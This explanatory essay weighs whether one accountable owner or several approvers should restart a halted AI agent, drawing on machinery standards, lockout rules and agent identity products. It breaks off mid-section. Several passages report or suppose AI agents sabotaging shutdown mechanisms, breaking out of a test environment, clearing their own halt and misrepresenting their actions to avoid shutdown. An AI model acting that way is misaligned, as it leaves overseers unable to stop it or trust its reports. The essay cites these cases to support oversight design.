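# Who may restart a halted AI agent: one accountable owner or several approvers

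## Halting an agent, clearing the halt and restarting it

An AI agent takes actions through tools and accounts, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. A company that lets an agent act on its behalf needs a way to stop it in an emergency, and after each stop someone must decide whether the agent may work again.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 2 a.m. the agent starts sending transfers to accounts the company has never paid, and an automatic rule in the payment system blocks the agent. The company has named one employee as the agent's owner, the person who answers for its operation, and that employee is asleep. The cause could be theft, a fault in the agent, or a batch of valid invoices from a new supplier. Nobody awake knows which, and more payments are due at 9 a.m.

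### Four states

A halt is an emergency stop that blocks the agent's actions until a human lifts it. After a halt, two separate steps must happen before the agent returns to work, so there are four states in all.

| State | What the agent can do | Event that brings it there |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Act through its tools and accounts | An ordinary start |
| Halted | Nothing, and start commands have no effect | A person or an automatic rule triggers the halt |
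| Cleared | Nothing yet, but a start command would now work | A human lifts the block |
| Restarted | Act again | A human gives a separate restart command |

The payments agent halted without any human involvement, but it can run again only after someone clears the halt. Restart authority is the recognised right to decide whether to clear it. A night-shift engineer may have an administrator password that would clear the halt but lack the authority to use it.

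An agent in the cleared state stays idle, which gives staff time to change its passwords or narrow its permissions. If they find something wrong, they can halt it again before it sends any payments.

### The emergency stop on a machine

Factories have long separated clearing a halt from restarting the machine. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for the red emergency stop button on a machine. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop stays in force until somebody intentionally resets it by hand at the stop device, and until then no start command works on the operations it stopped. The reset "shall not initiate machine start up".

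Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* applies this to a plant with several linked machines and a central control room. Operators cannot reset the stop from the control room. Somebody has to go to the button that was pressed, and may release it only after removing the hazard. Releasing it prepares the machine for a restart, but the European Machinery Directive requires a deliberate action on a separate control to start it. The switch manufacturer IDEC quotes another clause of the standard, under which a machine's instructions must tell users to inspect the machine for the reason for the stop before they disengage the button.

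Having to walk to the button helps make the restart safe because it puts a person in front of the machine. Software has no equivalent location, so the owner of the payments agent could clear the halt from a phone after seeing only the alert. A company that wants to apply the inspection rule to software therefore has to build the inspection into the clearing procedure, for example by making the owner go through the blocked transfers first.

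ISO's reset clause requires a person to reset the stop intentionally, but it does not specify who. IDEC notes that the standard also does not require measures to prevent unintended resets, and suggests a remedy for when several people enter a danger zone. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the pressed stop button and keeps the key, so nobody can restart the machine until all of them have removed their padlocks. This is stricter than a quorum that a company might set for an agent, such as any two of three approvers.

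### Why a restart needs more care than a stop

Under ISO 13850, designers must build the emergency stop so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". People consider those effects afterwards, during the inspection before the reset. This order makes sense because a mistaken restart can do more harm than a mistaken stop. If the automatic rule stopped the payments agent needlessly, some invoices go unpaid until morning. If somebody restarts it while the fault or the thief is still there, the company loses more money and may never recover it.

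Suppose that waiting until 8 a.m. costs $2,000 in late fees, that a proper inspection by then would find and remove any fault, and that restarting now with the fault in place would lose another $200,000. Restarting now is cheaper only if the probability that the fault is still there is below 1% ($2,000 divided by $200,000). After seeing a string of unexplained transfers, nobody at the company could honestly put it that low. These figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If waiting cost $50,000, the threshold would be 25%.

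Aviation regulators treat stopping and restarting in much this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled halting dangerous systems, describes the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrective actions every aircraft needed before flying again. OpenAI applies a similar presumption to its most severe monitoring alerts, according to an October 2026 opinion article in Gulf News: the company says the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

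Restarting an agent can cause harm unrelated to the original fault. Some agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents, recover from an interruption by running the interrupted step again from the beginning. If that step had already sent a payment, resuming sends it a second time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that recorded when and how often each action took effect. One of them, LangGraph, repeated completed actions in both its Python and JavaScript versions. Three others did not, so the defect is avoidable. But an owner who doesn't know how the agent's framework resumes work can double a night's payments by restarting it, even if the agent itself has no fault.

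Stopping by mistake usually does less harm than failing to stop, but there are exceptions. An emergency stop on an escalator can injure its riders. Perez explains that a chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and that an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. On current trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations doesn't apply the brakes, and the driver decides whether to continue to a platform where people can get out safely. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks (which grip the workpiece) and brakes may have to keep running through a stop.

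Perez describes an accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, that happened after a train had been stopped. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the town and applied too few hand brakes to hold it. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people.

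The equivalent danger for an AI agent depends on what the agent was doing. Perez imagines an agent that controls energy allocation and has cut the power to a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent does not bring the plants back, and people need water within days. For the payments agent, the danger is smaller but grows with time. A six-hour delay annoys suppliers, while a delay of six days might leave staff without wages. So how long an owner can take to decide on a restart depends partly on the state the halt left everything else in.

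### What a halt of software has to cover

Pressing the button on a lathe stops the lathe. An agent is harder to stop because its work spreads to other systems. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, go through the signals that an operator might take as proof of a halt and show what each one misses:

- The agent's process has ended. Tasks that it handed to remote systems, or scheduled for later, can still run.
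- The agent's access token no longer works. Other credentials derived from that token may still be valid, and services may go on processing what they have already accepted.
- A remote service has acknowledged a cancellation. The acknowledgement may mean only that the service will try to cancel.

All three can be true at once while a message is queued for a remote worker to carry out. In the payments case, that message could be a transfer instruction sent at 1:59 a.m. The Gulf News article uses a similar hypothetical and says staff have to check whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop.

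The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies note in their May 2026 joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that some agents can create further agents for parts of a task. A halt that covers only the parent leaves these sub-agents working. Cutting off everything the agent ever touched could interrupt legitimate work, since a worker process may also be serving another department with its own valid authorisation. Zhu and Wang's protocol tries to deal with both problems. It retires the halted agent's authority at the source, places a barrier at each service that could still carry out an action, and accounts for every message in transit. It then returns a verdict of quiet, not quiet or indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, and a timeout never counts as success. In their tests, an action scheduled before the halt still went through when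 the operator had only cancelled the task, and also when the operator had retired the authority but placed no barrier. The action failed when the operator had both retired the authority and placed the barrier. The tests involved no real providers, so they support the logic of the design but don't show whether banks and cloud services would supply the evidence it needs.

Khan's measurements suggest that ordinary tools fall well short of this. In all five frameworks with an approval step before an action, a pause for approval stopped one branch of the agent's work while a parallel branch went ahead. Transfer B could go out while the owner was still deciding whether to approve transfer A. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It may be rarer in everyday use, because on a more realistic set of customer-service tasks the models made their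 changes one at a time and the problem did not occur.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on securing AI agents in August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Besides stopping its process, they may have to restrict its network access and break its connection to the infrastructure that runs the underlying model. The NCSC counts the credentials available to an agent, including keys and logged-in sessions, as part of its "blast radius", the range of damage it could do, and recommends giving them the shortest workable lifetime. For riskier uses, it recommends making named individuals or groups responsible for the agent's activity. Turner mentions no rule for restarting the agent.

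The control that clears the halt must also be out of the agent's reach, because telling the agent to stay halted isn't enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Perez acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

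An agent could clear its own halt without intending to resist anyone. If the owner clears a halt by replying to an alert, and the payments agent can read and send the owner's email, the agent could write the reply itself. If the halt is a setting in a database the agent can write to, an agent with orders to finish the night's payments and fix any errors along the way might treat that setting as another error. TechTarget describes the usual remedy, a control system outside the agent's own reasoning and prompts. Khan built one, a gate that every outgoing action must pass, and it blocked all the violations found in the six frameworks while adding about a millisecond per action. The guarantee holds only if no action can bypass the gate.

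The same precaution applies to the records that the owner reads before deciding. The joint guidance warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, so an owner who relies on the agent's own account of the night may be misled. The NCSC advises organisations to make logs unalterable where they can.

### Who may stop, who may restart and who answers for it

Control over an agent covers at least three questions, which can have different answers, though people often speak of it as one power.

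Almost anyone can be given the power to stop something when a needless stop does little damage. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button in an emergency. Perez found that the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway let everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, lay a warning charge on the rails that obliged the next driver to stop. Fewer people hold this power where stopping is dangerous. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit gives the order. An automatic rule, not a person, halted the payments agent.

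Official texts tend to leave out who may restart a halted agent. Under the joint guidance of May 2026, as summarised by the law firm Hunton in *Cybersecurity Authorities Issue Joint Guidance on the Adoption of Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should decide before deployment who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and may suspend or terminate it, but that list does not include restarting. The EU's AI Act requires that humans be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but Perez notes that it does not specify who may order a suspension or on what conditions operation may resume. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven have binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains when a halted system may run again. For now, companies mostly have to write their own restart rules, and the Gulf News article sensibly advises doing so before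 an incident.

The third question is who answers for the result, which becomes a problem when that person did not make the decision. If the night-shift engineer uses the administrator password at 3 a.m. and the thefts resume, the owner answers for a decision that someone else made. If the company also requires the finance director's consent and the director is on a plane, the owner is held responsible for a delay they could not end. Perez cites legal scholars who call a person who takes the blame without having control a "liability sponge". The proposal to give the owner sole restart authority is partly an attempt to avoid this by having the same person make the decision and answer for it. The company can still let as many people as it likes stop the agent.

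## The case for one owner who alone can restart

Under sole authority, nobody can restart the agent without the owner's approval, and the owner needs nobody else's consent. A company could adopt one of these rules without the other. If it requires the owner's approval and someone else's, the owner has a veto but not sole authority, and part of the case for sole authority supports only a veto.

### From answering for a restart to deciding it

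The argument from accountability has four steps:

1. Restarting is a decision under uncertainty. An inspection can make it less likely that the payments agent still has a fault, or that a thief still has access, but it can't bring the probability to zero. Somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.
2. Somebody must answer for that judgement. The agent has no job, savings or licence to lose. The company will bear the loss, but its directors and suppliers will want a person who can explain why the payments started again.
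3. People answer fully only for what they could have refused. A restart by the night-shift engineer while the owner slept fails that test.
4. The person who answers for restarts should therefore hold the decision.

The point about refusal does not fully justify sole authority. Suppose the company requires both the owner and the finance director to approve a restart. Either could have refused, so it is fair to hold both accountable if the thefts resume.

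An owner who needs the director's consent to restart an agent can prevent a bad restart but can't end a needless halt. If the owner is accountable for the harm from delay as well as the harm from a mistaken restart, they need the authority to restart the agent without permission. This authority matters little when waiting until morning costs $2,000, but a good deal when it costs $50,000.

The argument for one accountable owner is strongest against a quorum. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two approvers can restart the agent over the owner's objection, and the owner must then answer for a decision they opposed. A company that wants both a quorum and an accountable owner could require the owner to be one of the two who approve.

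The argument also assumes that one person should be accountable for a restart. Two approvers could share that responsibility, as company board members do for decisions they make jointly. Supporters of a single owner reply that each approver may assume the other has checked, which experiments could test.

### Practical reasons for a single owner

When an agent halts at 2 a.m., the night shift needs to know whom to call. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, a blog post from a company that sells security services, describes an incident that touches finance, customer service and order fulfilment at once. In a business that has never rehearsed its response, the security team can struggle to work out who is accountable for what. Acora cites a survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton in which only about one in five businesses had tested their response plans for AI incidents.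 Without rehearsal, an instruction to ring the owner will probably work better than one that requires three people to confer.

Acora advises giving every agent a human owner who can intervene immediately, without several layers of approval. That advice is about stopping an agent, and it applies less well to restarting one, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

A single owner also prevents conflicting orders. If the head of finance tells the engineer to restart the agent and the head of security says to wait, the engineer needs a clear rule for which order to follow. Sole authority provides one, but a company could get the same clarity by naming a coordinator to collect approvals, or by ruling that any objection keeps the agent halted.

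A better reason to let one owner decide alone is that the owner knows the agent's task. An owner who knows that the company signed a contract with a new supplier last week may recognise the suspicious transfers as valid invoices within minutes. A security officer brought in as second approver might see only payments to unknown accounts.

Individuals and very small firms have few alternatives to a single owner. A freelancer who runs an agent on a home computer is its owner, user and administrator. In a firm of four people, a rule requiring three approvers would probably bring in people who don't understand the agent and who would add delay but little scrutiny. *Simple Override Beats Elegant Architecture*, an essay by Merivant, a small developer of agent software, describes a case in which a committee could have added little. A consultancy runs three agents on its own network, and one of them,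 a research agent, strays from its task. The human types "stop" and all three halt. After reviewing what happened, the human resumes only the agent that manages projects and leaves the research agent halted.

Merivant limits the proposal to one machine, one network and one human with authority, and excludes corporate hierarchies and hostile agents. The essay concedes that the human may be asleep at 3 a.m. Larger companies could still use its argument that operators will hesitate to press the stop button if recovery takes an hour of manual cleanup. Staff may likewise put off halting a misbehaving agent if they know that restarting it will take three signatures. Merivant offers no measurements, but a company can easily check whether its own staff hesitate.

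### Owners in current rules and products

Rules and products increasingly name a responsible person for each agent. They seldom give that person the power to restart it.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority updated in May 2026, recommends that companies using agents give each one its own identity and tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Accountability can therefore rest with something other than a named person. But a department can't make a decision outside working hours unless its members have agreed who decides.

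IMDA also divides duties among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. One team advises on risk, another builds and maintains the agents, and the staff who use the drafts approve them. For serious alerts, IMDA suggests halting the agent until a human reviewer can assess it. It doesn't specify who that reviewer should be or who may restart the agent, so the use case owner is accountable without being given the power to restart it.

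Another of its case studies comes closer to sole authority. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that covers only that cycle. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This authorises an ordinary start, but a company could use the same method after a halt, so that the agent restarts with limits its owner has just set.

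Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent an identity in a company's directory, much like an employee's account. Confusingly, the "sponsor" answers for the agent's purpose, while the "owner" is a technical administrator. Microsoft requires a sponsor for every agent identity but makes owners optional.

| Role | Who can hold it | Can disable the agent | Can re-enable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor (required) | People or groups | Yes | No |
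| Owner (optional) | People or software accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Manager (optional) | One person | No | No |
| Administrator (a separate directory role) | Authorised IT staff | Yes | Yes |

Disabling an agent stops it from obtaining the access tokens it needs to sign in to other systems. Re-enabling it, which corresponds to clearing a halt, lets it obtain them again. Until September 2026, Microsoft's documentation described sponsors as able to do both. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a public log of changes to that documentation, records the correction. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must ask an owner or an administrator to re-enable it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) records the same change to the instructions for sponsors.

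Microsoft's arrangement is almost the opposite of what the argument from accountability recommends. The person who answers for the agent's purpose can stop it but can't restart it, while technical staff can. No one has sole authority to restart it, because Microsoft allows several owners as backup for each other and administrators can also re-enable it. Since an owner can be a software account, a company could even let one program re-enable another.

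Microsoft expects sponsors to judge, during a security incident, whether an agent's behaviour was expected, while owners manage its credentials and settings. The split has a rationale, because restarting the payments agent safely requires knowing both whether the new supplier is real and whether somebody has replaced the stolen password. In a small firm one person may know both, but in a large one even an owner with sole authority would have to ask colleagues first. Asking for information is still quicker than getting consent.

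Vendors don't agree on who the accountable person is. Rencore, whose product tracks agent identities, describes the Entra owner as the human accountable for credentials, permissions and incident response, whereas Microsoft assigns business accountability to the sponsor. Rencore's product also counts owners whose accounts are no longer active, because someone who has left can no longer answer for the agent. A company that relies on one owner per agent has to notice when an owner leaves, before the next halt.

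The United Kingdom's Senior Managers regime makes named senior managers at financial firms personally answerable for their areas of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the regime with the Bank of England, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, the FCA expects senior managers to be personally accountable for their firms' AI systems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that they are judged on whether they took reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks in their area. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes an FCA director who told members of Parliament that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, but it adds that no enforcement case has yet shown what reasonable steps are.

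The regime assigns responsibility but lets the firm decide who can restart an agent. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. These could be different people. The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before settling how to govern them, so their staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged.

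In British practice, a senior manager answers for many decisions that subordinates make, which weakens the argument that whoever answers for a restart must also decide on it. The manager could have refused to deploy the agent, or refused to let the night shift restart it, and that seems enough control to make accountability fair. On this view, the accountable person should decide who may clear a halt and on what terms, but need not clear each one. A defender of sole authority can reply that a senior manager who chose competent staff and sound procedures has taken reasonable steps, even if the restart was a disaster. Somebody still has to answer for the restart itself, and that could be a more junior owner who made the decision, while the senior manager answers for the staffing and procedures.

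The FCA plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover delegated authority and accountability, and may soon have to address restarts. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed a full FCA and Bank of England survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. A mistaken restart is more serious when the agent moves money on its own.

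### The worker's lock

American factories have a rule that looks like a precedent for personal restart authority. Under regulation 29 CFR 1910.147 from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a worker who is about to repair or clean a machine shuts it down and locks the switch or valve that supplies its energy, so that nobody can turn it on. The lock must identify the worker who applied it, and normally only that worker may remove it. Before the lock comes off, staff inspect the machine and check that everyone is clear of it. After the lock is removed, they tell the affected employees before the machine starts.

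Like sole authority, lockout gives the power to restart to a named individual, whom a supervisor in a hurry can't simply overrule. But the worker holds the key because their hands are inside the machine, rather than because they manage it. Lockout protects the person exposed to the danger, who has every reason to be careful and knows best whether the danger has passed. The owner of the payments agent may lose their job after a bad restart, but the money at risk is the company's, so under the lockout model the finance director has a better claim to a lock than the owner does.

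The precedent fits better when the owner is also the person at risk. Someone whose personal agent pays bills from their own bank account is in roughly the same position as the repair worker, and has a strong claim to decide alone whether to restart it.

Even a worker's lock gives only a veto, because removing it doesn't start the machine or remove anyone else's lock. When a crew works on a machine together, one authorised employee has primary responsibility for the group, but each member also puts a personal lock on a shared device or box and removes it only when they stop work. The machine stays off until the last lock is gone. Group lockout is therefore a unanimity rule, like the padlocks on an emergency stop button. The person who answers for the crew's protection can't restart the machine while another member's lock is in place, so group lockout separates accountability from the power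 to restart alone, which the argument from accountability links together.

When the worker who applied a lock isn't available, OSHA allows the employer to direct its removal under a documented procedure that is as safe as removal by the worker. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure that they know the lock is gone before they start work there again. In a letter of interpretation, OSHA (2000) called "one person, one lock, one key" the preferred practice but accepted a master key if the employer tightly controls who can use it. An owner with sole authority to restart an agent would similarly need at least a deputy for when the owner is unavailable.

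### Blame without control

Naming an owner and giving them the power to restart an agent does not guarantee that they control the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people blamed a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

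One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed the system had too much water, so they overrode the automatic safety system and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

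Newspapers blamed human error. Without denying that the operators made mistakes, Elish points to others who contributed to the accident. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the clogged filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Designers had built a control room that misled its operators.

The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps but lacked a correct reading. An owner who clears a halt because of a misleading dashboard would be in the same position, and sole authority would not help. It might make matters worse, because with one name on the approval, investigators can easily overlook the vendor that shipped the fault or the manager who demanded that payments resume by 9 a.m.

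Supporters of sole authority can answer that they want to end blame without control, and that an owner who can refuse a restart has more control than one who is only named on an organisation chart. This holds only if the owner can refuse in practice. To do that, the owner needs records that the agent couldn't have altered, enough technical help to understand them, and a boss who accepts that the agent may stay halted past the deadline. It would also be fair to hold the owner responsible only for the decision to restart, judged on the evidence available at the time, and to hold whoever caused the original fault responsible for that fault.

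IMDA offers some ways to keep human approval from becoming a formality. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and a company can require written reasons for high-risk decisions. It can also monitor how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, because rare rejections and fast answers may mean that they are approving without looking. This monitoring suits people who approve actions every day, but an owner who handles two halts a year makes too few decisions to reveal a pattern. The company would have to learn from rehearsals instead, and Acora recommends running one for each agent.

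### When several parties can stop the same agent

Often nobody can control the restart alone, although the argument for sole authority assumes that one person could. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who gets to push the button when AI comes embedded in business software, the vendor or the chief information officer of the company using it. The article also describes a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to halt them. If a developer used that power, an owner at a customer company could not undo the halt.

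Existing products divide control over whether an agent can run. Rencore records whether Microsoft has disabled a customer's agent identity, for example because of a breach of the services agreement. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that the customer's administrators can also place a temporary hold on every agent at once. The hold leaves each agent's own settings unchanged, so an owner could re-enable one agent and find that it still can't sign in.

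Control is divided further when agents deal with other companies' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and no single one can do this. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority. An owner at one company can restart that company's agent in any of these settings, but it is only in the first that the company can also ensure every other agent involved is ready for the restart.

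Companies can reduce the problem by keeping agents within boundaries they control. The drug company MSD, in another of IMDA's case studies, limits an agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's products unless MSD approves wider use. This reduces the number of systems a restart can affect, although the vendor can still stop its agent. Contracts can settle some of the remaining issues, such as how quickly a vendor must tell the owner why it stopped an agent.

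In British finance, the FCA's position is that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when a third party supplies the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The firm can therefore name an owner whose approval it requires before the agent works for it again, whatever the vendor does. If the payments agent's vendor suspends it and later lifts the suspension, the agent should stay idle until the owner also agrees. The owner can thus veto a restart even when control is divided, but can restart the agent alone only if the owner's own company halted it.

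IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. For restarts, this rule would stop an owner from using the agent to get around a spending limit. If the company requires two signatures on any transfer above $100,000, and a $200,000 transfer is waiting in the agent's queue, the owner should not be able to release it alone by clearing the halt.

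## The case for requiring several approvers

Some companies require two signatures on a large transfer because any one signatory could be mistaken, dishonest, under threat or impersonated. Supporters of multi-party approval apply the same reasoning to restarts. They argue that no one person should be able to cause a high-stakes action alone, however senior they are and however securely they log in. Seniority doesn't make the owner of a payments agent harder to threaten. A secure login helps show who is approving the restart, but not whether that person has read the logs or has a stake in the company receiving the transfers.

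Requiring several approvers usually means requiring a quorum, such as any two of three named people. The principle requires only that there be at least two approvers. It doesn't specify who they are, what each one checks or whether the owner must be one of them.

### Two keys in the missile silo

The best-known two-person rule is the one for nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), its purpose is to stop anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or carrying out a procedure on it without authorisation. In missile silos the rule is partly enforced by physical design. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, crews must turn two keys within a short interval, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. The Air Force replaced the 2013 instruction in 2020, but its *AFI91-116* (2024)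 still requires at least two authorised persons.

The rule does not apply to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Military advisers can give advice if the president asks for it, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told PBS that nobody else has to approve it. People further down the chain check that the order is authentic, using a code the president keeps close at hand.

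One person decides on a launch and several people must carry it out, so both sides of the restart debate can cite the example. Supporters of sole authority can point to the president's decision, but a president facing an incoming attack may have only minutes to make it, while a halted payments agent can usually wait until morning.

A company could copy the arrangement by letting the owner decide alone but requiring two people to carry out the restart. The night-shift engineer would phone the owner, confirm that the instruction was genuine and that the owner had reviewed the blocked transfers, and then enter a second approval. The engineer would not need to judge whether the new supplier was real. This would stop a thief who had only the owner's password, but it would not prevent a mistaken restart by an owner who had misread the evidence.

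Even the Air Force's 2013 instruction let crews break its rule when an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or the security of a weapon.

### Dual authorization and separation of duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control called dual authorization in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under this control, a command runs only if two authorised people approve it. NIST presents it as a protection against insider threats and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. Each organisation chooses which commands the control covers, so a company could include the command to restart a halted AI agent.

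NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. That warning applies mainly to stopping an agent, but it also applies to restarting one when the halt itself endangers people, as in Perez's example of an agent that has cut the power to desalination plants.

Separation of duties means giving different people different parts of a job. In NIST's example, the staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its audit functions. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, explains that two people are much less likely to collude than one person is to misbehave alone.

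For a restart, separation of duties could mean that one engineer repairs the agent, the owner decides whether to clear the halt, and neither can edit the logs. The owner keeps sole authority because nobody else has to consent. A company that finds a quorum too slow can therefore use separation of duties to get some of the protection against dishonesty that a quorum provides. When one person fills every role, as a freelancer with a personal agent does, Missouri's guideline calls for compensating measures such as extra auditing.

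### One approver and one exact action

Iman Schrock of the company EMILIA Protocol has proposed in detail how software could check whether people have approved an agent's action. The proposal is set out in two Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Both are individual drafts without IETF endorsement, and the one on quorums expires in March 2027 unless Schrock renews it.

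Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, starts with a single approver:

1. An agent proposes an action, and software writes out its details. In Schrock's example, the action is a wire transfer of $2.4 million to a particular account.
2. The software puts the details into a standard form and calculates their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
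3. The approver's device displays the details. The approver signs a record containing the fingerprint, the version of the company's approval policy, the service that will carry out the action, a number used only once and an expiry time. In the example, the record expires 15 minutes after the software issues it.
4. The service checks the signature before it acts, and accepts the approval only once.

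An approval for one transfer therefore can't release another, and an agent can't approve a transfer it proposed. Schrock describes the receipt as evidence that the service can use when it decides whether to act.

In a July 2026 version, Schrock wrote that the receipt binds "a named, accountable human approver" to one exact action. The August version refers to an "enrolled approver key", which is more accurate because the signature proves only that somebody used the key. The company's directory of approvers links the key to a name. A thief using the owner's key would produce the same receipt as the owner.

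### How EP-QUORUM tests for several approvals

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) extends the receipt to several people, who each sign separately for the same action. The company writes a policy in advance that lists the eligible approvers and their roles. The policy states how many must approve, whether they must be different people, whether their order matters and how much time may pass between signatures. Each signature covers a fingerprint of the policy, so nobody can collect signatures under one version and use them under another.

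In threshold mode, any of the listed approvers can sign, in any order, as long as enough of them do. In ordered mode, they must sign in the order listed. Schrock's example requires a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general to sign in turn. If that policy required only two approvals, the first two people on the list would have to give them.

Neither mode allows a compromise in which the owner and any one colleague must approve. Suppose the list contains the owner, the finance director and the head of security, and the policy requires two of them. In threshold mode, the director and the head of security can restart the agent without the owner. In ordered mode, with the owner first and the director second, the director must also approve. A company that wants the compromise would have to combine two policies, one that only the owner can satisfy and one that either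 colleague can.

Before acting, the service runs ten checks. The approval fails if any check fails or if the service meets something it doesn't recognise.

1. The policy has a recognised mode, requires at least one approval and lists at least one approver.
2. Every signature is valid. One bad signature invalidates the whole set, even if enough good ones remain.
3. Every signature covers this exact action.
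4. Every signer is on the list in the role they signed under.
5. The signers are different people from each other and from whoever proposed the action.
6. The signers used different keys.
7. There are enough approvals.
8. In ordered mode, the signers match the order of the list, and each signature has a later time than the one before.
9. If the policy demands proof of the order, each signature after the first covers a link to the previous approval.
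10. Every signature falls within the permitted time of the first, which is 900 seconds by default.

The rule that approvers must be different people compares their registered identifiers, so it would miss an employee registered twice. The rule that they must use different keys catches that employee if both registrations use the same key, but not if the employee has two devices with separate keys. Whoever registers the approvers has to prevent this. A company can switch off the rule on different people, which would let one person fill two places by using two keys. Until September, doing so would also have switched off the rule on different keys, but Schrock has since made that rule unconditional.

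Nobody can approve an action they proposed, so an owner who submits the restart request can't count towards the quorum. Under a two-of-three rule, both other approvers would then have to agree. The company can avoid this by having the night-shift engineer submit the request.

The default 900-second window starts at the first signature, not at the halt. If the owner signs at 4:40 a.m., the finance director has until 4:55, and after that the approvers must start again. Schrock intends the window to stop an attacker from completing a half-finished approval later by compromising one of the remaining approvers. The default leaves little time for an inspection between signatures, so unless the company sets a longer window, approvers would have to finish inspecting the agent before the first of them signs. The window relies on the times in the approval records, which somebody could backdate, so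 the service needs its own trusted clock to enforce expiry.

### The flaw in the ordering rule

The order of approvals matters when one depends on another. The owner of a payments agent might be willing to restart it only after a security engineer has confirmed that a stolen password no longer works. An auditor would later want proof that the engineer signed first.

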